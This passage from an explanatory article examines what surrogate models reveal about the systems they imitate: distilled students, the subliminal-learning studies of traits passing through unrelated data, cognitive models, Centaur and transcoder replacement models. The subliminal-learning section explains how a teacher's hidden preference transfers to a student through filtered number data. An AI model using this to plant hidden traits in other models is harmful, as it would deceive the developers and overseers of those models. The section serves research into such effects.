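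Similar performance did not guarantee similar internals either. Haskins and Adams scored internal similarity at 0.95 for GPT2 and its student and 0.89 for BERT and its student, although the BERT pair performed more alike on the task. BERT's student also scored 0.77 with GPT2, which was not its teacher, so 0.89 is weaker evidence of similar internals than it seems.

### High fidelity that misses the point

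A surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs.

| Model | R² on the actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
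| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over an ordinary linear model came from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. The surrogate did even worse than the ordinary linear model because fitting the network's outputs also meant copying some of its errors. Despite its high fidelity, the surrogate does not show why the network predicts costs better than a linear formula.

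Making the surrogate more flexible can create a different problem. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) studies explanations that describe an image classifier in terms of concepts, such as wheels or windows. Each concept is a direction in the classifier's activations, with a weight for its importance to a label. Researchers score such an explanation with a surrogate meant to recover the classifier's outputs from the concepts. One existing method trains a surrogate with about a million parameters.

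Kumar and Ahuja tested the scoring methods on explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation used the classifier's own final-layer weights, and the worst used random directions and random importance weights.

| Surrogate used for scoring | Agreement for the perfect explanation | Agreement for the random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, about 1 million parameters | 9.0% | 97.6% |
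| Linear, no trained parameters | 100% | 1.3% |

Random directions can preserve much of the information in the activations, and a flexible surrogate can learn to extract the label from that information. The high score then reflects what the surrogate learned and is not evidence for the explanation. A version of the large surrogate trained with a different loss scored about 6% on both explanations, so its scores did not distinguish them either.

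The linear surrogate has limits too. When Kumar and Ahuja randomised only the importance weights, the surrogate still matched the classifier's top label for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities had an error of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also applies only to the final layer, where the classifier's own computation is linear.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the design. Researchers give a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on these requests and answers, and ask it about animals.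 In the main experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that loved owls came to prefer owls too (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). Removing references to the trait from the data did not prevent this.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), if a student has the same starting weights as the teacher, training it on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions.

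A simplified case shows the idea. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's weights move by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J d, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

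d · s = η |J d|²

which cannot be negative. This holds for any input, so number sequences can work as well as questions about animals. If d was a small gradient step towards preferring owls, then s cannot, to a first approximation, reduce that preference. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative. The argument covers only small steps, and the overlap it guarantees may be tiny or zero.

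Tang and colleagues measured how much a shared origin matters in Pythia, a family of small open language models. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on number sequences from those teachers, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference. The rise in the table is the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, counting only students that exceeded every control.

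| What teacher and student shared | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The theorem applies most directly to the top row. Models that begin pretraining with the same random weights but see the data in a different order no longer share a starting point when fine-tuning begins. The weak transfer in the other rows therefore needs another explanation. In OLMo, another model family, the median rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other pairs.

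Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. This may be partly because the full probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. In a related experiment, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer. So the preference was passing largely through the content of the teacher's outputs, which a student can learn from whichever model it started as.

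Subliminal learning also depends on the model and the training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning is typically absent when training can freely change all of a model's weights, but can be strong when training is restricted to low-rank changes. Tang and colleagues, however, found it in a Pythia model with all weights free to change.

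### What a shared origin adds

The argument that equal outputs leave the odds unchanged assumed that outputs were the only link between original and surrogate, but the two can also be linked by a shared base model. If a mechanism in the student was present in the base model, the teacher probably inherited it too, unless fine-tuning changed it. An investigator with access to the base model can look for the mechanism there, in which case the student adds little evidence.

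The student is more useful for learning what fine-tuning changed. In the Pythia experiments, when students shared a pretrained model with a biased teacher, only 3% failed to show the teacher's preference more strongly than the controls did. A student without the preference would therefore be strong evidence that its teacher lacked it. When students shared neither initial weights nor data order with the teacher, 81% failed to exceed the controls, so the absence of the preference would be only weak evidence. These rates apply only to similar teachers and training methods.

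A student can share a teacher's trait without sharing the mechanism behind it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. These random numbers produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Students can therefore acquire the same preference from different information in the teacher's outputs.

Blank and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by the teacher and student. They measured how an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's direction from its activations while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for the animal. When they reset the student's activations along its own direction to the base model's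 values, more than half of the preference disappeared. These results are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than both models naming the same animal, but they leave part of the student's preference unexplained.

Students also learned random directions that Blank and colleagues had added to a teacher's activations, without acquiring any recognisable trait. A student can therefore share part of a teacher's internal state without showing it in its behaviour. In the main experiments, the teacher and student had a similar internal state with similar effects, but the teacher's shift came from an instruction in its prompt, while the student had no such instruction and produced the shift through changed weights.

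## Cognitive models fitted to human and animal choices

Psychologists have long used surrogates for people and animals. They propose a process that might produce a subject's choices, adjust its parameters until its predictions match those choices as closely as possible, and treat the fitted process as a hypothesis about what happens inside the subject. Two well-known papers explain why a close match is weak support for such a hypothesis.

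Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, took up a dispute about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. He argued that behaviour could not settle it, because a theorist can convert a theory of one kind into a theory of the other kind that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose a picture theory has three stages: E encodes what a person sees as a picture, T transforms the picture, and D turns the result into a response. Let f be a translation from pictures into sentences that loses no information, so that its inverse f⁻¹ recovers the picture. A sentence theory can then use the stages

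E′ = f E, T′ = f T f⁻¹, D′ = D f⁻¹

where the rightmost operation comes first. Together they give

D′ T′ E′ = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The sentence theory is clumsier, because it translates back and forth, but that only affects how plausible it was to begin with. Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could separate the two. Psychologists call this kind of match model mimicry.

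Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?*, pointed out that a good fit does not show what other results the theory could have fitted. Suppose rats repeat a rewarded choice 80% of the time. A theory that treats every whole percentage from 1 to 100 as equally likely gives this result a probability of 1 in 100. A theory that allows only 76 to 85, each equally likely, gives it 1 in 10, so the result favours the second theory by ten to one, although both fit perfectly. Readers also need to know how precise the data are and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan argue in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* (2023) that prediction and explanation inevitably diverge when researchers fit large models with weak theoretical commitments to limited samples of noisy behaviour.

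Mimicry is especially easy when a model predicts one choice at a time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the other becomes better without warning. Suppose the change comes after trial 50 of 100 and a person switches once, on trial 56. A model that ignores rewards and always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it made its own choices, it would never switch. The paper therefore separates predictive performance, where the model is given the person's history before each choice, from generative performance, where it is given only its own.

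### The recovery test

Psychology's main remedy for mimicry is the recovery test. Suppose researchers simulate 100 animals that average past rewards and 100 that infer which option is currently better, then fit a model of each process to every animal's choices, with these results:

| Process in the simulated animals | Averaging model fits best | Inference model fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 90 | 10 |
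| Inference | 30 | 70 |

Suppose the averaging model fits best in 90% of sessions simulated from it and in 30% of sessions simulated from the inference model. If it also fits a real animal best, the likelihood ratio in favour of averaging is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. If the inference model fits best instead, the evidence for inference is stronger, with a ratio of 70 ÷ 10, or 7. Longer simulated sessions usually reduce how often the wrong model fits best. Researchers also check parameter recovery, which is whether the fit returns the learning rate or other settings they used in the simulation.

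The table covers only the processes that researchers simulated. If the real animal uses a different process, one of the two models will still fit best, just as one of Suppes and Groen's five counting models had to fit best whether or not the children counted.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, tried to avoid depending on hand-written candidate models. As a surrogate for each subject, they fitted a separate recurrent network that carries a few numbers from one trial to the next. After every trial, the network receives the subject's last action, the state that followed and the reward, updates its numbers, and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

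They used eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks:

| Task | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Reversal learning: two options, and the better one changes without warning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice |
| Two-stage: each action usually leads to one of two states, which pay off at changing rates | 4 rats, 10 mice |
| Two-stage, where the usual destination of each action also changes | 17 mice |
| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people |
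| Four options whose rewards drift | 918 people |
| The original two-stage task, with a second choice in each state | 1,961 people |

In the animal tasks, the competing models were more than 30 classical models from three families. Model-free learning adjusts the value of an action according to the reward that follows it. Model-based learning also uses knowledge of which states each action tends to lead to. Bayesian inference tracks the probability that a given option or state is currently the better one.

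In every animal dataset, a network with a given number of units predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of changing quantities, though some of the gains were small. Two units were enough in the first two animal tasks and four in the third, and larger networks did no better. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, against 2 to 10 for a classical model, which makes them more flexible. Ji-An and colleagues therefore scored all models on trials not used for fitting.

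### Reading the network as a dynamical system

A network with one unit has only one number to track, and its preference between two actions captures it completely. Ji-An and colleagues express this preference as a logit:

L = log(probability of action 1 ÷ probability of action 2)

They then plot how much L changes on each trial against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. With this plot, called a phase portrait, they can compare a network with a classical model even though their equations differ.

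A small calculation shows how the curves can differ. In the simplest model-free learner, action 1 has value Q, action 2 has value −Q, and a reward r for action 1 changes Q to

Q + α(r − Q)

where α is the learning rate, here 0.2. In the Bayesian model, p is the probability that action 1 is currently the better one. If the better action pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, a reward for action 1 changes p to

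0.7p ÷ (0.7p + 0.3(1 − p))

leaving out the small chance that the two have just swapped.

| Model | Reward for action 1, starting from indifference | Reward for action 1, when action 2 is strongly preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | Q rises from 0 to 0.20 | Q rises from −0.90 to −0.52 |
| Bayesian inference | p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 | p rises from 0.05 to 0.11 |

A surprising reward has a larger effect than usual on the model-free learner and a smaller one on the Bayesian model. When no reward comes, the model-free learner drifts towards indifference, while the Bayesian model treats a failure of action 1 exactly like a success of action 2.

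The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys resembled model-free learning in both respects. It also had features that none of the classical models included, such as a learning rate that depended on how strong the current preference was.

In a two-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues found an unusual rule for unrewarded trials. The value of the chosen action moved towards the value of the other action instead of towards zero. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 0.2, the other has a value of 0.6, and values move a quarter of the way on each trial. A failure would lower the chosen action's value to 0.15 under the usual rule but raise it to 0.3 under the new one. The researchers added the new rule to a classical model, which then outperformed models with the usual kind of forgetting and did nearly as well as the two-unit network.

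### What recovery establishes

Ji-An and colleagues ran recovery tests on simulated model-free, model-based and Bayesian agents in the reversal and two-stage tasks. The tiny networks predicted each agent's choices as well as the model that had generated them, and the best network had as many changing quantities as the agent. The network can therefore take on any of these strategies, so a resemblance to one of them is unlikely to be a quirk of the architecture. The researchers also trained a separate network to distinguish sequences generated by models with a newly found feature from those generated by models without it. Its classifications of the animals' own choices also supported the new features.

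The simulated agents were all fairly simple, and animals may be more complex. Ji-An and colleagues note that a network can miss a quantity that changes very slowly, or need extra units to represent a strongly nonlinear process, so the number of units is only an estimate of how many quantities the animal tracks. The equations that define the units also limit the dynamics a very small network can produce.

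The one-unit phase portrait also describes behaviour. It shows how the probability of each choice changes after each outcome, and any system with the same choice probabilities would have the same portrait. It can count against exact Bayesian inference, which predicts different choices, but it cannot distinguish a brain that stores one preference from one that stores two values and compares them, if both always give the same probabilities. Anderson's translation applies to the units as well, since anyone can recode a network's numbers and adjust its weights to compensate. A claim about which neurons hold the value, or whether any do, needs recordings from the brain.

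The method also needs a lot of data. A network fitted to one subject needed between 500 and 3,000 trials before it beat the classical models, and the people in these datasets completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a larger network on all subjects and distilled it into a tiny network for each individual. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. In the human tasks, distilled networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. Pooling subjects makes inferences about an individual less direct, because a pattern in one person's network may partly come from other people's choices.

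### An artificial agent that looked model-based

Ji-An and colleagues also applied phase portraits to an artificial agent, a 48-unit recurrent network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task. Such an agent adapts to changing rewards through its activity while its weights stay fixed. This one earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for random choice and 0.68 for an agent that always knew the better action. Earlier researchers had taken the choices and prediction errors of similar agents as evidence of model-based learning.

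The portraits suggested a different strategy. The agent's preferences changed much as they would under Bayesian inference, but differently from those of the model-based learners fitted to its choices. The match was not exact. In the Bayesian model, a given preference and outcome always produce the same change, but in the agent the change also depended on earlier history. The agent's choice probabilities were directly available, so this comparison did not require fitting a network to its choices first. The comparison shows that a coarse behavioural measure, such as how often an agent repeats a rewarded action, can make one strategy look like another.

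### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Centaur is a much larger surrogate for human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained additional weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

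They scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. The first row of the table covers new participants in experiments that Centaur was trained on. The other rows cover new experiments.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
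|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-stage task with a new cover story, about magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. It had some advantage in the comparison because it could pick up a participant's habits from the history in its prompt, while Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit such models to individuals. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-option task and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

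Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activations to predict brain activity, fitting a linear regression for each brain region to scans of 94 people doing the two-stage task. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although the training data contained no brain scans. In a second dataset, from people reading sentences, the advantage was barely significant overall (p = 0.045) and not significant at any single layer.

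A regression of this kind shows that the activations contain information related to brain activity. Any system that represents the state of the task, such as the last reward, will contain some of this information. The regression does not show that Centaur uses the information as people do. Showing that would require changing the activations and observing the effect on Centaur's choices.

### Removing the task

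Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. For the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or deleted everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it had no instructions and when it had a misleading instruction. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. But it did significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the removed text.

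The results with altered instructions can be interpreted in other ways. Without the instructions, the text still described each trial and its outcome, so a careful reader could work out much of the task. The order to answer "J" came before a record of a person who had never received it and did not always press J, so a good predictor of that person's choices should ignore it.

The result of the test with only the choices is harder to explain away. A model cannot use rewards that are missing from its input, so its success on two tasks must come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that, without the task in its input, Centaur could still beat cognitive models, but that it did worse than them on other tasks when the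 choice history was removed. These patterns are real, since people's choices do depend on their earlier ones, but a model can then score well largely by predicting habits in an experiment about learning or reasoning.

### Making Centaur choose for itself

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate its own choices, which they regard as a much stronger test than prediction. In a task that measures exploration, it earned about as much as people did and sought out uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-stage task, its simulated participants ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as the human participants did.

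Namazova and colleagues got worse results from Centaur. For a reversal task, they generated choices from a simple model-free learner with known parameters. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it switched less clearly after the better option changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own choices looked more like the learner's. In the exploration task, Centaur failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Both teams' results on the exploration task can be correct because they measured different things, and a model can earn about as much as people do on average while exploring at different times.

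Like a recovery test, the reversal experiment uses a known process, but Namazova and colleagues did not fit Centaur to the learner. A full recovery test would fine-tune Llama on the choices of simulated learners and then search its activations for the quantities those learners track.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a system would probably fail a severe test if the claim about it were false. Mayo's *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* discusses how the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues apply this idea to networks that recognise objects. In one experiment, people and networks learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged, and both seemed to succeed. When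 the researchers then swapped the upper and lower parts, people changed their answers but the networks did not, because they had learned the parts and not the arrangement.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues never tested Centaur severely. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers explains that all 160 comparisons measured how well Centaur predicted withheld data, and none involved changing a variable to test a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour. When his team made such changes, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly in a short-term memory test, where people manage about seven. In a reaction-time task, it gave correct answers and reported a time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for.

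The digit result bears directly on mechanism. If limited memory shapes how people learn and choose, a model without that limit must reach the same choices in some other way. The reaction-time result is less informative about how Centaur computes, because Centaur writes its response time as text, but it does show that no time-consuming process constrains the response times Centaur writes.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) raises Roberts and Pashler's question of what the model could not have fitted. It argues that the same method would probably fit almost any regular data, including results that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. It also compares the model's 70 billion parameters with its 10 million data points. Binz and colleagues trained only 0.15% of those parameters, so the fairer figure is about 105 million,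 or about ten trained parameters per choice.

Binz and colleagues reported that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's choices with only 35%. This shows that the finished model is tuned to people. It does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same procedure might have fitted the artificial agent equally well if it had been trained on that agent's choices.

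### LAPITHS and the ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that reading Centaur as a model of the mind commits the "ascription fallacy", which is treating human-level performance as a sign of human-like computation and then using theories of human thought to explain the machine's outputs. Their framework, LAPITHS, scores a system on its structure as well as its behaviour.

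For the two-stage task, they listed four features that theories of human learning would require and judged that Centaur had one of them, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. They judged that it lacked step-by-step learning from feedback, a human-like limit on memory, and explicit calculation of where each action leads. Centaur scored 0.17 for structure and 0.96 for matching human performance, both out of 1. Combining these with a third score for the range of abilities it covers, and giving structure half the weight, produced an overall score of 0.42. The overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when they varied the weights.

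The memory judgement agrees with Bowers's digit test. The other two judgements are less secure, because Da Pelo and colleagues inferred them from Centaur's design without examining its activations. They argue that Centaur cannot learn during the task because its weights are frozen, but the tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues also have fixed weights once fitted, and they learn from each reward by updating their activity. Centaur might do something similar, or might represent where each action leads. Finding out would require examining its internal states.

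Da Pelo and colleagues also use an experiment to argue that Centaur's fit is not special. They ran five general-purpose language models on the two-stage task and obtained scores between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But they had given these models a file listing which options would pay off on each trial. When they withheld the current outcomes, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

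The brain comparison by Da Pelo and colleagues has a similar weakness. They asked three language models to state the activity of 14 brain regions, and the resulting patterns correlated at 0.86 to 0.93 with real scans. The prompt included an example of a typical pattern, and they acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the models copying it. Such high correlations are evidently easy to obtain, but Centaur's result came from a different method. The argument that matching outputs do not establish the mechanism does not depend on either experiment.

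### How Centaur's developers describe its use

Some of the dispute is about what Centaur's developers claim. The NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* presents Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Binz and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, calling it a computational model and saying that the next step is to translate it into a unified theory of cognition. According to Bowers, a *Nature* editor rejected his team's critique partly because "the authors have acknowledged that Centaur is not a theory". The editor added that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers replies that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limit on short-term memory.

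In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), Binz says researchers could try out experiments on Centaur before running them on people, or use it to develop new theories. In the same article, Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time through different mechanisms.

Binz and colleagues give an example of the second use. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used a separate language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive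 ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which improved the model's fit score (lower is better) from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5.

This use requires only that Centaur predict well, so it would work even if Centaur reached its predictions in a completely inhuman way. The predictions show which choices are predictable, and so where a simple model still leaves something to explain. The resulting explanation is the weighted average, which researchers can test on new participants.

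### Why the tiny networks' internals are better evidence

Neither surrogate's internals provide much evidence about the brain, but a rule found in a tiny network is better evidence about how a subject chooses. Ji-An and colleagues could examine everything the network carries from one trial to the next, and they had checked how it behaves when fitted to known learners. They could also add a new rule to a classical model, such as the drift towards the other action's value, and test that model against the animal's choices.

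Centaur lacks this support. Binz and colleagues suggest examining its internal representations in future work, and regard anything found there as a source of hypotheses about people. A stronger reading is harder to justify because Centaur began as Llama and was then trained on human choices. Suppose an investigator found that Centaur keeps a running average of recent rewards. Llama may have learned to do that from ordinary text, in which case Centaur would probably do it whatever method people use, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Finding the average in Centaur but not in Llama would be more informative, since it would have come from the training on human choices. Even then, the investigator would need to know how often the same training produces a running average when the choices come from people or simulated learners who do not keep one.

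## Transcoder replacement models of language models

Researchers fitted Centaur and the tiny networks to choices because they could not record the steps that led to those choices. Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every intermediate number and fit a surrogate to those numbers too. A transcoder is one such surrogate. It is a wide network with few units active at a time, trained to reproduce the output of one part of a language model from that part's input. Substituting transcoders for the parts they imitate produces a replacement model, whose steps people may be able to read.

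Two hypotheses about how a language model works may predict the same outputs but different intermediate activations. A surrogate fitted to those activations can then provide evidence for one hypothesis over the other, which weakens the argument that equal outputs leave their odds unchanged. The surrogate still can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same inputs and outputs for each part it imitates, because the transcoder is trained only on those inputs and outputs.

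### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

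x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is a token's vector at the start of the layer. Each step only adds to the vector, so at any point it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights, called an attention pattern, over that token and the ones before it. It then adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to the token's vector. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It computes its neurons' activations from the token's vector and converts them back into a vector of the original length. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a logit for every possible next token.

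Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with a much larger number of features, in the hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing. From the MLP's input x it computes

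z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc and determines how strongly the feature responds to x. It also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ × the sum of the activations in z

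The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero on any given input. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

To see whether people could read the features, Dunefsky and his colleagues examined 50 random ones from a transcoder for Pythia-410M, mixed with features from another method so that they did not know which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features. They also derived how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later layer at the same token:

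contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The second factor is the same for every input, so some of the connections between features can be read from the weights alone. Comparing one feature's encoder vector with the starting vectors of all the tokens in GPT2-small's vocabulary showed that the feature responded most to endings of European surnames, mainly Polish ones such as "kowski".

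### Cross-layer transcoders

Language models often repeat or amplify the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature can add to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. The features at layer k have activations

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k)

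where x_k is the residual stream at that layer. JumpReLU gives zero up to a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The estimated MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = the sum, over k from 1 to l, of W_dec,k→l a_k

Training fits all the layers together by minimising

the sum, over layers, of |ŷ_l − y_l|² + λ × the sum, over all features, of tanh(c × |w_i| × a_i)

Here y_l is the real MLP output, w_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore acts roughly as a count of active features.

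Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

| Original | Features in the largest transcoder | Average number active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The cross-layer design is easier to read but may misdescribe how the original model reaches its answer. One prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves the model to supply the country for Copenhagen. Ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. In the longer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter version omits it, and Ameisen and colleagues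 say the cross-layer transcoder would then be mechanistically unfaithful.

### The full and local replacement models

The full replacement model runs by itself on any text. It computes attention as usual, but every MLP output comes from the transcoder. Errors in one layer can compound because they give later features off-distribution inputs. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts where the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%, to leave out trivial cases, so the figure does not apply to text in general. As with distilled students, the figure also needs to be compared with the agreement rate of an unrelated model.

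For a single prompt, researchers can close the remaining gap by building a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the denominators it uses to rescale vectors. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators at these values, and add to each transcoder output a constant error term:

e_l = y_l − ŷ_l

| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
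|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | From the transcoder alone | From the transcoder, plus a constant error term |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Copied from the original |
| Valid for | Any text | One prompt |
| Match with the original | Same top token on about 50% of selected prompts | Exact |

The local replacement model matches the original exactly by definition, because the error term e_l is the difference between the MLP's output y_l and the transcoder's output ŷ_l. If one number in the MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder gives 3.5, the error term is 1.5. If a transcoder with random weights gave −40, the error term would be 45 and the match would still be exact. The match is therefore certain whether or not the two models share a mechanism, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence that they do.

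The original model and the local replacement model can respond differently to an intervention. If the intervention changes an MLP's input, the original computes a new output, while the local replacement model adds a new transcoder output to the old error term. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well the two models' responses to interventions agree.

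### Building and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) measures how strongly its decoder vectors, carried along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, match the target's encoder vector. With attention and the denominators frozen, these effects are linear, so a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

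Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3. It receives 2 from Texas features, 1.5 from features for naming a capital, 0.5 directly from Dallas features and 1 from an error node. Its total input of 5 exceeds the threshold, so it is active, and the graph attributes 40% of that input to the Texas features. The error node has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain where its 20% comes from.

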